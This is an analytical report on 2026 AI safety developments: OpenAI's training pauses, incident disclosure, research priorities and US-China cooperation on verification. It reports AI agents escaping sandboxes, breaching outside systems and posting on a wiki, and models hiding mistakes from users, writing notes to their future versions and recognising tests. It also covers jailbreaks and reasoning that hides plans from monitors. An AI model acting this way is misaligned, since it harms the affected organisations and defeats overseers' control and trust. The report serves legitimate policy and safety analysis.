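Human control includes the ability to stop training, which OpenAI did twice in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that by 18 August the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, on the latest models intended for release. Eight days later, the company's largest planned run was still on hold. After the September incident, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. At the end of September, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, citing security problems.

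These decisions suggest that companies can still stop despite competition. OpenAI accepted delays to its most valuable work, and no law appears to have forced it to. Other AI executives supported a slower pace in September, which may have made restraint easier.

But the training pauses came only after agents had got out. On 27 June staff could have stopped the run that was misusing the shared service, but they saw no need to. Their pause in early July shows that pausing achieves little if people misunderstand the problem. They repaired the service, then restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents had a new message board the next day.

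The September pause was more thorough. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, which it had already spent weeks strengthening. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed what it found and says that no route to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October, after an eleven-day pause that was long enough to repair known flaws but hardly long enough to develop a new alignment method.

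OpenAI's head of alignment research, Kai Chen, seems to agree that the problem remains. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes Chen as saying that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed". OpenAI has since released a successor to the model it held back, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision only delayed that line of models.

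### Whether existing methods would have been enough

The 2026 Singapore Consensus judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and OpenAI's findings about the July attack largely support this. The company had monitors that it did not run on the tests and product safeguards that it left out, and its staff had warnings. If even one of these had worked as intended, the attack might well have ended early or never begun. California similarly calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

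One safeguard, the sandbox, failed even though OpenAI had tested and validated it. The agents got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's makers knew about. Using the same sandbox more carefully would not have helped, but a design that did not depend on a single barrier might have.

The July evidence suggests that companies needed to apply the safeguards they already had more urgently than they needed new research. Capability also mattered, because running a test without monitors is a minor lapse if the model cannot escape its sandbox, and weaker models mostly could not. The same lapse became dangerous as models improved, which is one way control can fall behind capability even when nobody becomes more careless.

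Formal risk ratings are also counter-evidence. Anthropic and METR rated the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models as low. This is compatible with Claude's breaches of three companies' systems, because the rating is about catastrophe and the breaches did not come near one. A low rating is good evidence that today's failures are survivable, but it is little evidence of how often they happen or whether people would notice them in time.

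### How incidents come to light

The public record depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in September outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an old German wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI had known about the posts but had not disclosed them. It explained that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI also acknowledged some other cases, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after third parties had made them public.

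OpenAI then adopted a disclosure policy and published six reports. The reports describe models that, among other things, hid mistakes from users, wrote instructions for future versions of themselves, and uploaded a file to the internet to cite it as a source. CNA notes that OpenAI warned the six reports are not a complete list and do not measure how often such things happen.

California alleges that by mid-November OpenAI had disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents to the public but more than 80 to the state's investigators. If so, the public knew of roughly a third. The incidents counted were not necessarily successful attacks. California's list includes incidents at Australian government websites, and the complaint also mentions foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. Affected organisations may wait a long time to hear about such cases, because AI companies have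 often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The channel through which the United States and China plan to warn each other of AI incidents relies on companies to supply the warnings, so late disclosure would delay those too.

OpenAI complains that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). The complaint has some merit. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened, and Cohere, a Canadian company, says that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. OpenAI may have reported so many incidents partly because it has looked hard for them. Since July it has been reviewing its models'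 past activity, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. The public record does not show whether a developer that has found nothing has safer models or has not searched.

Independent investigation helps, but it has limits. OpenAI gave METR over a thousand unredacted transcripts but chose which dates METR could examine, and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR says that any redaction important to its conclusions was explained. It stands by those conclusions, but admits that while drafting the report it worried that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

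Case reports also leave out the times when nothing went wrong. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. The 700 attackers were 3.5 per cent of the total if there were 20,000 agents, and 0.8 per cent if there were 90,000. The share is presumably far lower outside such tests, but nobody has published the figures needed to work it out. Without them, a rise in incidents is hard to interpret. If incidents double while the number of agents triples, the rate per agent falls by a third even though there are more incidents.

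METR wants independent investigators to examine serious cases routinely. According to The Decoder, they would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner by conducting narrower ones. To show how often such cases occur, companies would also have to publish how many runs they monitored, under what conditions, and how many alerts proved false.

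## Where experts agree on research priorities and on the gap

Incident reports record what has gone wrong so far, but they don't establish which unsolved problems should get money and people first. Governments have mostly asked panels of scientists to answer that question. The panels largely agree on what to study, even though their members disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### How the Singapore Consensus came about

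The best-known shared agenda is the Singapore Consensus, which began with a one-day meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a committee of eight scientists drafted the text from earlier research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. All participants could then comment, in person and in writing, over several rounds. For the 2026 edition, Singapore held a two-day meeting in May with participants from 13 countries, and the committee grew to 14.

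Neither edition describes a vote, so "consensus" seems to mean that a passage stayed in the text after attendees commented on it. The attendees took part as individuals, and their employers have not endorsed the result. Casper and Mindermann also acknowledge that the contributors to the 2026 edition do not all agree on how to prioritise the research it lists.

Neither account of the process gives criteria for choosing participants. According to SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the organisers' page for the first meeting, the document "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus" on important research areas. Organisers with that aim are unlikely to invite many people who think the subject is misguided, so the absence of open dissent in the text is weak evidence about what AI researchers in general think.

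The agenda is better evidence that scientists from rival countries can agree on a list of research priorities. Going by their affiliations, five of the 14 committee members in 2026 work in China, six in North America and three in Singapore. Contributors that year came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. None came from a large Chinese technology company in 2025. Staff of the British, Japanese, South Korean and EU bodies that deal with AI safety also contributed in 2026, but nobody from their American counterpart did. The agenda therefore has visible support among researchers at American companies, but not from the US government.

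### Four areas of research

Risk assessment is research on how likely and how severe a harm would be. One of its problems is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Casper and Mindermann cite an example from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Claude Opus 4.6's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

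A related problem is estimating the worst that a model might do. A tester who gets a model to misbehave knows it can behave at least that badly, but cannot rule out worse behaviour, however many other tests the model passes. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests missed that GPT-4o had become so eager to agree with people that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Researchers also want "double-blind" testing, in which outside testers can examine a model but cannot copy it, and the developer does not learn exactly which tests they ran.

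The development area covers ways of building systems that behave as intended. Much of it now concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Users can retrain an open-weight model until its safeguards disappear, and methods that are supposed to permanently remove dangerous knowledge fail after several hundred steps of retraining. Keeping the knowledge out of the training data seems to work better. In one experiment, filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as methods applied after training did. Researchers do not yet know which other abilities this works for.

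The same area includes robustness to jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. Participants in a large competition made more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems already in use. Developers have made such attacks take much more work, but nobody has made them impossible.

Control, in the narrow sense of monitoring a finished system and intervening, includes checking whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. If the right answer in a multiple-choice test is always B, a model may choose B because of that pattern but write a logical argument for B instead. Punishing bad plans in the written reasoning can make this problem worse, because the model may learn to hide the plans rather than drop them.

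Control research also includes scalable oversight. One gap is that developers already use AI systems as overseers, but nobody has verified that those systems are aligned. Casper and Mindermann add that better oversight could help companies build AI that is too capable for people to monitor reliably. They warn against "safetywashing", the use of safety to justify research that does not make people safer on balance. Contributors can evidently agree to list a topic while doubting some of the work done in its name.

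Societal resilience means preparing for failures and misuse that prevention did not stop. Its research problems include tracing the actions of AI agents back to someone responsible, patching software faster than attackers can exploit it, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and finding out how companies use AI internally to develop more AI. Casper and Mindermann list basic measurements that researchers still have to develop, including whether automated safety progress is keeping pace with automated capability progress.

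The scientists who call for more research because safety is falling behind also think that nobody can yet measure part of the gap. They are probably right that it exists, since they can point to larger investment in capability and to specific methods that have stopped working. But this is still a judgement based on several kinds of partial evidence rather than a measurement, even though a hundred people share it.

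The gap also varies by area. For AI-generated images of sexual abuse, Casper and Mindermann consider the science comparatively mature, and the main obstacle is that companies do not standardise and adopt the safeguards. Adequate methods do not yet exist for overseeing systems that may try to evade oversight, so international research has much more to add in that area.

### What changed in a year

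The 2025 edition had only three areas, with societal resilience as a subsection of control. The contributors made it a separate area because a growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention was not enough. They also moved the monitoring of AI's spread and use into the new area. They gave open-weight models, AI agents and interactions among agents their own sections because these had become more capable and widespread. A companion report adds ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

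The wording about the gap also became somewhat stronger. In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues wrote that the existing science "does not fully cover all risks", which is true of nearly any science. The 2026 wording was that it "does not adequately cover some severe risks". By then, several developers had reported that they could no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help someone make a biological weapon.

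Both editions nevertheless state that current systems are not capable enough to cause a loss of control, meaning a situation in which people have no clear path to regaining it. The 2026 meeting took place two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. People contained that attack, so it does not contradict the claim, but it shows how much can go wrong without a loss of control.

### Other panels and surveys of researchers

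The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, assesses the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them, but it does not set a research agenda. More than 100 independent experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations guided the 2026 edition, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Nomination by many governments makes it harder for one organiser to choose only like-minded people, though governments may have their own preferences.

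The first edition of the report, which Tegmark and colleagues quote, found that experts disagreed widely about how likely humans are to lose control of AI within the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it would be severe enough to deserve attention.

People can disagree this much about the danger and still support the same research. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units. A research programme would cost 2 units and remove a quarter of the risk, while a slowdown would cost 100 and remove three-quarters.

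| Believed chance of disaster | Expected benefit of the research (cost 2) | Expected benefit of the slowdown (cost 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 75 | 225 |

To use invented numbers, someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent should support the research but oppose the slowdown, while someone who puts it at 30 per cent should support both. Agreement on a research agenda is therefore weak evidence of how worried its supporters are, and it may break down as soon as somebody proposes a more demanding measure.

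The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between mainly Chinese and Western scientists, have gone further than the Singapore Consensus. Their 2023 statement recommended that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The Singapore Consensus calls for more investment but sets no such target. In Beijing in 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Later that year, in Venice, they called AI safety a global public good and proposed international funds for research on safety and verification.

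These three efforts are less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, sits on the Singapore committee and has helped to lead the Dialogues. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin also sit on the Singapore committee and have taken part in the Dialogues. Agreement among the three efforts may therefore reflect the influence of a small group more than it shows that three sets of experts reached the same view separately.

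Surveys also cover people outside this circle. The largest, by the research group AI Impacts, has answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues (Grace et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). In late 2023, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", with five options from "much less" to "much more". About 70 per cent chose "more" or "much more", compared with about half in the group's 2016 survey.

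Only about 15 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted responded. If 70 per cent of them wanted more safety research, that is about 10.5 per cent of everyone contacted. The true share of everyone contacted could in principle be anywhere from 10.5 to 95.5 per cent, depending on the views of those who did not respond. It is unlikely to be near either end, but people who care about safety may have been more willing to respond, which would make 70 per cent an overestimate.

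The question was also easy to say yes to, because respondents did not have to say what society should give up in exchange, and the definition of safety research was broad enough to include work on bias and policy. Safety research has also grown quickly since 2023, so some of those who wanted more may now have what they wanted.

Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a smaller survey from 2025, found that 78 per cent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. Many researchers may therefore support safety research in general without knowing the arguments behind particular parts of it. O'Brien and colleagues' *Expert Survey: AI Reliability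 & Security Research Priorities*, another smaller survey from that year, collected 53 specialists' ratings of 105 research areas and produced the kind of ranking that the Singapore Consensus lacks. That ranking would be more useful to a funder, but 53 specialists in a subject are poor judges of how much money it should get compared with others.

Agreement on research topics does not oblige anyone to fund the research or use it. *Strengthening global AI safety*, a commentary published by the OECD, presents the 2025 Consensus as a research roadmap for governments and developers, but they are free to ignore it. For example, OpenAI staff contributed to the 2025 Consensus, which described monitoring AI systems' activities as a conventional method. The next year, the company did not switch on its monitors for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

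### The view that research needs more time

Some supporters of the research agenda, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doubt that it can succeed at the current pace of development. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in 2023 when early results on reasoning models convinced him that machines meaningfully smarter than people would arrive within his lifetime.

OpenAI's chief scientist worries about how models will behave in unfamiliar conditions, according to Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA*. He distinguishes goal alignment, which means carrying out instructions correctly, from value alignment, which means keeping to acceptable principles even in new or hostile situations. Current methods can produce good behaviour in known conditions but do not guarantee it in new ones. He also fears that models will learn to reason in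 ways that do not appear in readable language, which would weaken the monitors that rely on it.

Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become more common until there are shared safety standards. He also wants governments to prioritize international coordination on AI. Diario TI adds that his proposal would include common risk thresholds, external audits, and pauses when a developer cannot show that the risks are under control.

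Pachocki's position is more moderate than some headlines suggest. He claims that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", which leaves open continuing at that speed for a while. He does not want to abandon AI research, and he thinks advanced systems could help with alignment and with defending infrastructure. He proposes making further progress conditional on safety, whereas some campaigners want a worldwide moratorium that would halt frontier development first and require evidence afterwards.

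Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, reads Pachocki as promising that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, while admitting that OpenAI cannot solve the problem alone. In Gan's race model, a single laboratory that slows down achieves only about a quarter of what a rule for all three laboratories would. This result supports Pachocki's admission and explains why someone who wants a slowdown would ask for international coordination even if his own company is willing to stop.

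Outsiders have trouble judging how urgent this is. Pachocki bases his expectations partly on OpenAI's internal results, as Mowshowitz and Diario TI note. Readers in other companies or governments have to decide how far to trust him, and he has a commercial interest in the answer. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that Pachocki called for a slowdown on the same day that OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Three days earlier, the company had introduced GPT-6 Astra as its most capable model. A warning that AI may soon outstrip people also advertises the company that makes it. Strict common standards may also be easier for a large company to meet than for a small one.

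But the commercial incentive to issue warnings is mixed, because acting on them can be expensive. In 2026 OpenAI paused valuable training and held back a model. Scientists also have interests, since nearly everyone who helped to write the Singapore Consensus would benefit from more money for safety research. One of the approaches it lists is "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system proposed by Bengio that would check the actions of AI agents. These interests are a reason to give more weight to evidence that outsiders can check, and to notice whether those who ask for external audits submit to them, but they don't show that the warnings are wrong.

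### The case against a slowdown

The most developed alternative comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. A new method must first become a useful product, and people and organisations then must change how they work, which can take decades. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, because companies and regulators demand reliability. On this view, society has much more time to adapt than the growth in AI's test scores suggests.

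Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that control depends on aligning a superhuman mind. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it, and argue that people can limit its power without solving every problem its capability raises. For example, a highly capable AI system cannot easily empty a bank account if it doesn't have the password. Auditing, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs already limit other technologies in this way.

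They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few developers, which they think would concentrate power and leave everyone more vulnerable if the restrictions failed. They prefer a policy of resilience, which puts them surprisingly close to the scientists in Singapore, who made resilience a separate area a year later. Both groups would spend money on monitoring, incident reporting and stronger cyberdefence. They disagree mainly over whether those measures would still be enough for much more capable systems.

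The Hugging Face attack supports part of each side's argument. Ordinary security practices might well have prevented it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But slow adoption offered no protection, because OpenAI was using its newest model internally before any customer had it. Casper and Mindermann consider such internal uses among the most consequential. The adoption delays that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on do occur in hospitals and banks, but an AI company can use a new model as soon as it finishes training.

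Their distinction between capability and power is also harder to maintain as AI gets better at breaking into computer systems. Restricting access limits a system's power only if the system cannot remove the restriction, and OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox. Both optimists and pessimists are extrapolating when they estimate how many layers of security people would need against a much more capable system, which is an empirical question.

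AI researchers as a whole were divided over a slowdown when AI Impacts surveyed them in 2023. About 35 per cent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 38 per cent preferred faster progress, and 27 per cent favoured the current speed. These answers predate the incidents of 2026 and may have changed since. Twice as many respondents wanted more safety research as wanted slower AI, so a government that proposed only the research would have found it much easier to win scientists' support.

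## Which safety research rival countries can share safely

Even when scientists support a research agenda, a government deciding whether to share the results with a rival also has to consider what the rival would learn. Academics following existing rules on scientific cooperation typically check a foreign partner's identity and military links, and consult sanctions and export-control lists. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, few such rules deal with the technical details of the work, so a partner could pass every check and still learn something its government can use.

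Bucknall and colleagues therefore judge the research itself against four dangers. It might advance AI capability everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give a partner a chance to do harm. The first two dangers are different. Suppose the leading country scores 100 on a capability index and its rival scores 90. If a new joint method adds 5 points to both, the gap stays at 10, but both countries have more powerful AI to control. If the leader instead hands over a method it already uses, the rival rises to 95 and the gap halves. A government that cares only about its lead would accept the joint method and refuse the handover. A government worried mainly about catastrophe might do the opposite, although in some race models a smaller lead is dangerous too.

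### Safety research that also makes AI more capable

Training on human feedback makes a model more capable as well as safer. Raters may prefer a refusal over bomb-making instructions, but they also prefer code that runs over code that crashes. A country that teaches a rival to do this training well therefore passes on both safety and capability.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely safety scores follow general capability:

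1. They collected the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the combination along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A figure of 100 per cent means the same order, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

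| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
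| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Several supposed safety benchmarks were therefore hard to tell apart from ordinary capability tests. Engels and colleagues even used Chatbot Arena to measure general capability when they studied oversight. A developer could train a bigger model, score higher on such a safety benchmark and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

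The correlations measure whether capable models score well on safety, not how much safety research adds to capability. A method could make models more truthful without making them better at anything else. The critique of scalable oversight is also weaker than it seems, because a debate experiment that uses QuALITY's questions measures how much the debate helps a weak judge, not how well the strong model answers by itself.

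The benchmarks with negative correlations are probably the better guide to what rivals could work on together. More capable models were more sycophantic, so ordinary progress made the problem worse and fixing it required separate work. But these results are from 2024 and cover models far weaker than today's, such as Llama 3, so the pattern may have changed. Chen and colleagues' AI agents found newer methods for reducing sycophancy and deception, which suggests that developers can improve some safety properties separately from general ability. However, the study checked only whether the methods reduced general ability, so an unwanted gain would have gone unnoticed.

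### Four research areas and their risks

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas where governments or scientists have begun to cooperate or have proposed to. Verification mechanisms confirm claims about an AI system or the resources behind it. Protocols are written procedures, such as what a company should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Infrastructure means shared computing power or software for safety research, and evaluations are tests of the models. The table summarizes their reasoning.

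| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely if it only confirms known facts | Avoidable in many cases | Possible, through hardware details or inspections | Possible, through backdoors that hide cheating |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by choice of topic | No direct route, but states can bend standards |
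| Infrastructure | Possible, though the addition may be small | Less likely, as partners can watch shared systems | Possible if it builds on national systems | Considerable, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations | Only indirectly, by setting a target | Possible, through ways of drawing out full abilities | Depends on the subject | Small for shared datasets, larger for joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals, but they do not advise against the other two. Both easier areas deal mainly with what the parties already know. Verification could merely confirm or refute a developer's claim that it used a particular dataset, whereas finding out what data a model learned from would uncover something new. Protocols similarly record existing practice, but they are more political because a country may push for standards that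 favour its own companies. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of international telecommunications standards that Chinese companies and officials promoted and then enforced on foreign companies in China, though they consider such misuse the exception.

The four areas are broad, and the choice of project can matter more than the area. Formal verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, might reveal properties that the system's developers did not know about. Inspect, the British institute's software for running evaluations, counts as infrastructure, but sharing it reveals little. Sharing tests of the systems that monitor AI also seems less risky than sharing tests of the models. These tests would be an obvious thing to share after the Hugging Face attack, because monitoring was so important in it.

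These ratings are structured expert judgement. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure how often joint projects leaked secrets or how much capability a rival gained from them. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so the ratings may miss risks that worry the Chinese government more than the US government. Bucknall and colleagues also leave the benefits of each area to later research, so a low risk rating is a reason to consider a project but does not show that it is worth doing.

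A Peking University framework, set out in *超越二元论* (祁, 2025), instead sorts AI relations between countries by how dangerous a use of AI is and how easily people can recognise the danger. Its categories range from joint development to cautious isolation. It classes commercial and social uses as lower risk, and military uses and critical infrastructure as high risk. It also covers cases where two countries judge the same risk differently, so that one may want to cooperate more than the other. Bucknall and colleagues' approach is more useful for choosing a research project, because research questions about the same military or commercial system can be harmless or highly sensitive.

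### How to check a claim without seeing the model

Verification research is relatively safe to share, partly because a country can often confirm what it needs to know without learning how a rival's model works. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists facts about a training run that special hardware might confirm, including the amount of computing power and data used, the number of parameters in the model, and whether the model learned from particular types of data. The hardware could show that a run stayed within agreed limits, or that the model passed a safety evaluation, without revealing the exact figures.

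Simple arithmetic can sometimes show whether a country has kept to a limit on training. Suppose two countries agree that no training run may use more than 10²⁶ operations. One of them declares a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, that trained a model for 90 days (7.8 million seconds). The most the chips could have done is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million = 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the limit. An inspector can check this by confirming the number of chips, their speed and the dates, without knowing anything about the model. It is much harder to confirm that training did not continue in another data centre, which the inspector also needs to know.

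A country might also want proof that a rival uses the same model it tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to provide this proof with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that protects the code and data inside it, even from the computer's owner.

1. Inside this environment, the computer calculates a hash of the model's parameters and the code that runs it. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the original changes, and nobody can practically reconstruct a model from it.
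2. The computer calculates the hash again during the safety evaluation and after the model goes into use. If the fingerprints match, the model is the same.
3. To connect the model to its declared training, inspectors re-run parts of the training and compare the results.

Inspectors could check a run by repeating a random sample of its segments. If 5 per cent of the segments were false and inspectors re-ran 60, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. In a run of 10,000 segments, this would add only 0.6 per cent to the computation. But random checks are worse at finding small violations. If just 0.1 per cent of the segments were false, the same check would catch the fraud only about 6 per cent of the time.

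A model whose fingerprint matches may still be unsafe, because the evaluation may have been poor or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Its behaviour also depends on the surrounding software. OpenAI's models behaved far better with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions than without them, and a hash of the parameters alone would not show that difference.

In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that this method was one to four years away, and it was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. Countries could exchange their own evaluation results within a year, but unverified results would provide very little confidence. Another approach, the zero-knowledge proof, uses cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025),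 one prominent version, the ZK-SNARK, still required enormous extra computing power in early 2025 and did not keep a model's architecture secret.

Countries could also check that every publicly available model matches a declared training run. If every model matched, a large undeclared run would be less likely. The check would miss models that developers never release, which is a serious gap because such a model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

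### Two joint projects compared

Suppose the United States and China are considering two projects. One would develop a way to verify how much AI training a data centre does. The other would test how much both countries' models know about biological weapons.

Neither project would do much to advance AI everywhere. Counting chips and hours would not help anyone build a better model. A weapons test does not improve a model either, but developers often treat difficult tests as targets, and this test would be a dangerous target.

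The weapons test could help a rival much more. To find out the worst a model can do, testers need techniques that draw out its full abilities, and the same techniques can make it more useful. For example, telling models to "think step by step" is valuable in evaluations and has also greatly improved their performance on many ordinary tasks. A country that secretly wanted AI for a weapons programme could also use the test to measure its progress.

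Both projects could expose secrets. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security systems. The two countries could limit this by using a device that works independently of the chips' design, or by agreeing in advance on what inspectors may see, as the Open Skies Treaty did for the sensors on surveillance flights. The weapons test is harder to protect because the questions are sensitive. A good test would focus on the steps that stop most people from making a weapon, so anyone who read it would learn which steps those are.

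A hostile partner could exploit joint work on either verification tools or weapons-related tests of AI models. It might hide a backdoor in a verification tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, but developing weapons-related tests that way would be reckless. Joint testing may also give the partner privileged access to the other side's models, possibly with their safeguards switched off.

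The data-centre project is clearly safer, but it may be less useful at first, because the tool has little to verify unless the two governments have agreed to limit training. The weapons test concerns a danger that several developers already say they cannot rule out. As a reasonable compromise, the governments could agree on how to conduct such tests, including what result should cause alarm, while each country keeps its questions and models to itself. Each would then have to trust the other's reported results, unless verification research also provided a way to check them.

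### What Chinese and American experts propose to share

Unofficial meetings between experts have produced other suggestions. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terminology, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (肖, 孙 and colleagues, 2026). Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, also went to China in spring 2026 with two other American experts for unofficial talks on loss of control, according to *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026). Another of the institute's researchers co-wrote Bucknall and colleagues' analysis.

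After the September 2026 summit between the US and Chinese presidents, Liu Chong proposed that the two countries start with a common vocabulary for AI risk, according to 최 in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*. Liu directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Under his proposal, the countries would agree on how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a growing risk should slow or stop training. They would not have to share core technology or model parameters.

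This overlaps with Bucknall and colleagues' suggestion of a common definition of an AI incident, which they class as a protocol. Agreement between mostly Western researchers and an institute close to China's security services is better evidence than either source alone, because the two have different interests. With a shared definition, another country would at least know whether to expect a warning about a case like the posts OpenAI's agents made on the German wiki, which OpenAI did not class as a security incident.

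Liu's proposal also serves Chinese interests. He wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risk information because many of their best models are closed to outsiders. He also prefers a system that adjusts to changing risks over fixed "red lines". Flexibility is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but a country can verify compliance with a fixed limit more easily.

His colleague Li Yan suggests that the two countries notify each other of major AI incidents and rehearse their responses to extreme scenarios (李, in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*). They could also exchange experience, since China has rules for algorithms and AI-generated media, while the United States has more practice in releasing frontier models safely. On the American side, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends a way to define urgent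 safety concerns and share AI research.

Even a shared vocabulary may be hard to agree on. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes Brian Tse of Concordia AI as saying that Chinese and American experts largely agree about AI risks but describe and rank them differently. Their governments are further apart. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* explains that Beijing's definition of AI safety includes preventing politically sensitive content, so a joint benchmark for "safe" answers could reward censorship. The countries would do better to define particular events, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer system without permission, than to define "safety" itself. Huw Roberts of the Oxford Internet Institute considers a joint definition of "loss of control" a more important step than a hotline, according to 联合早报's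 *既要防失控又不愿落后 中美AI安全治理各走各路？*.

### Whether any cooperation builds a rival's skills

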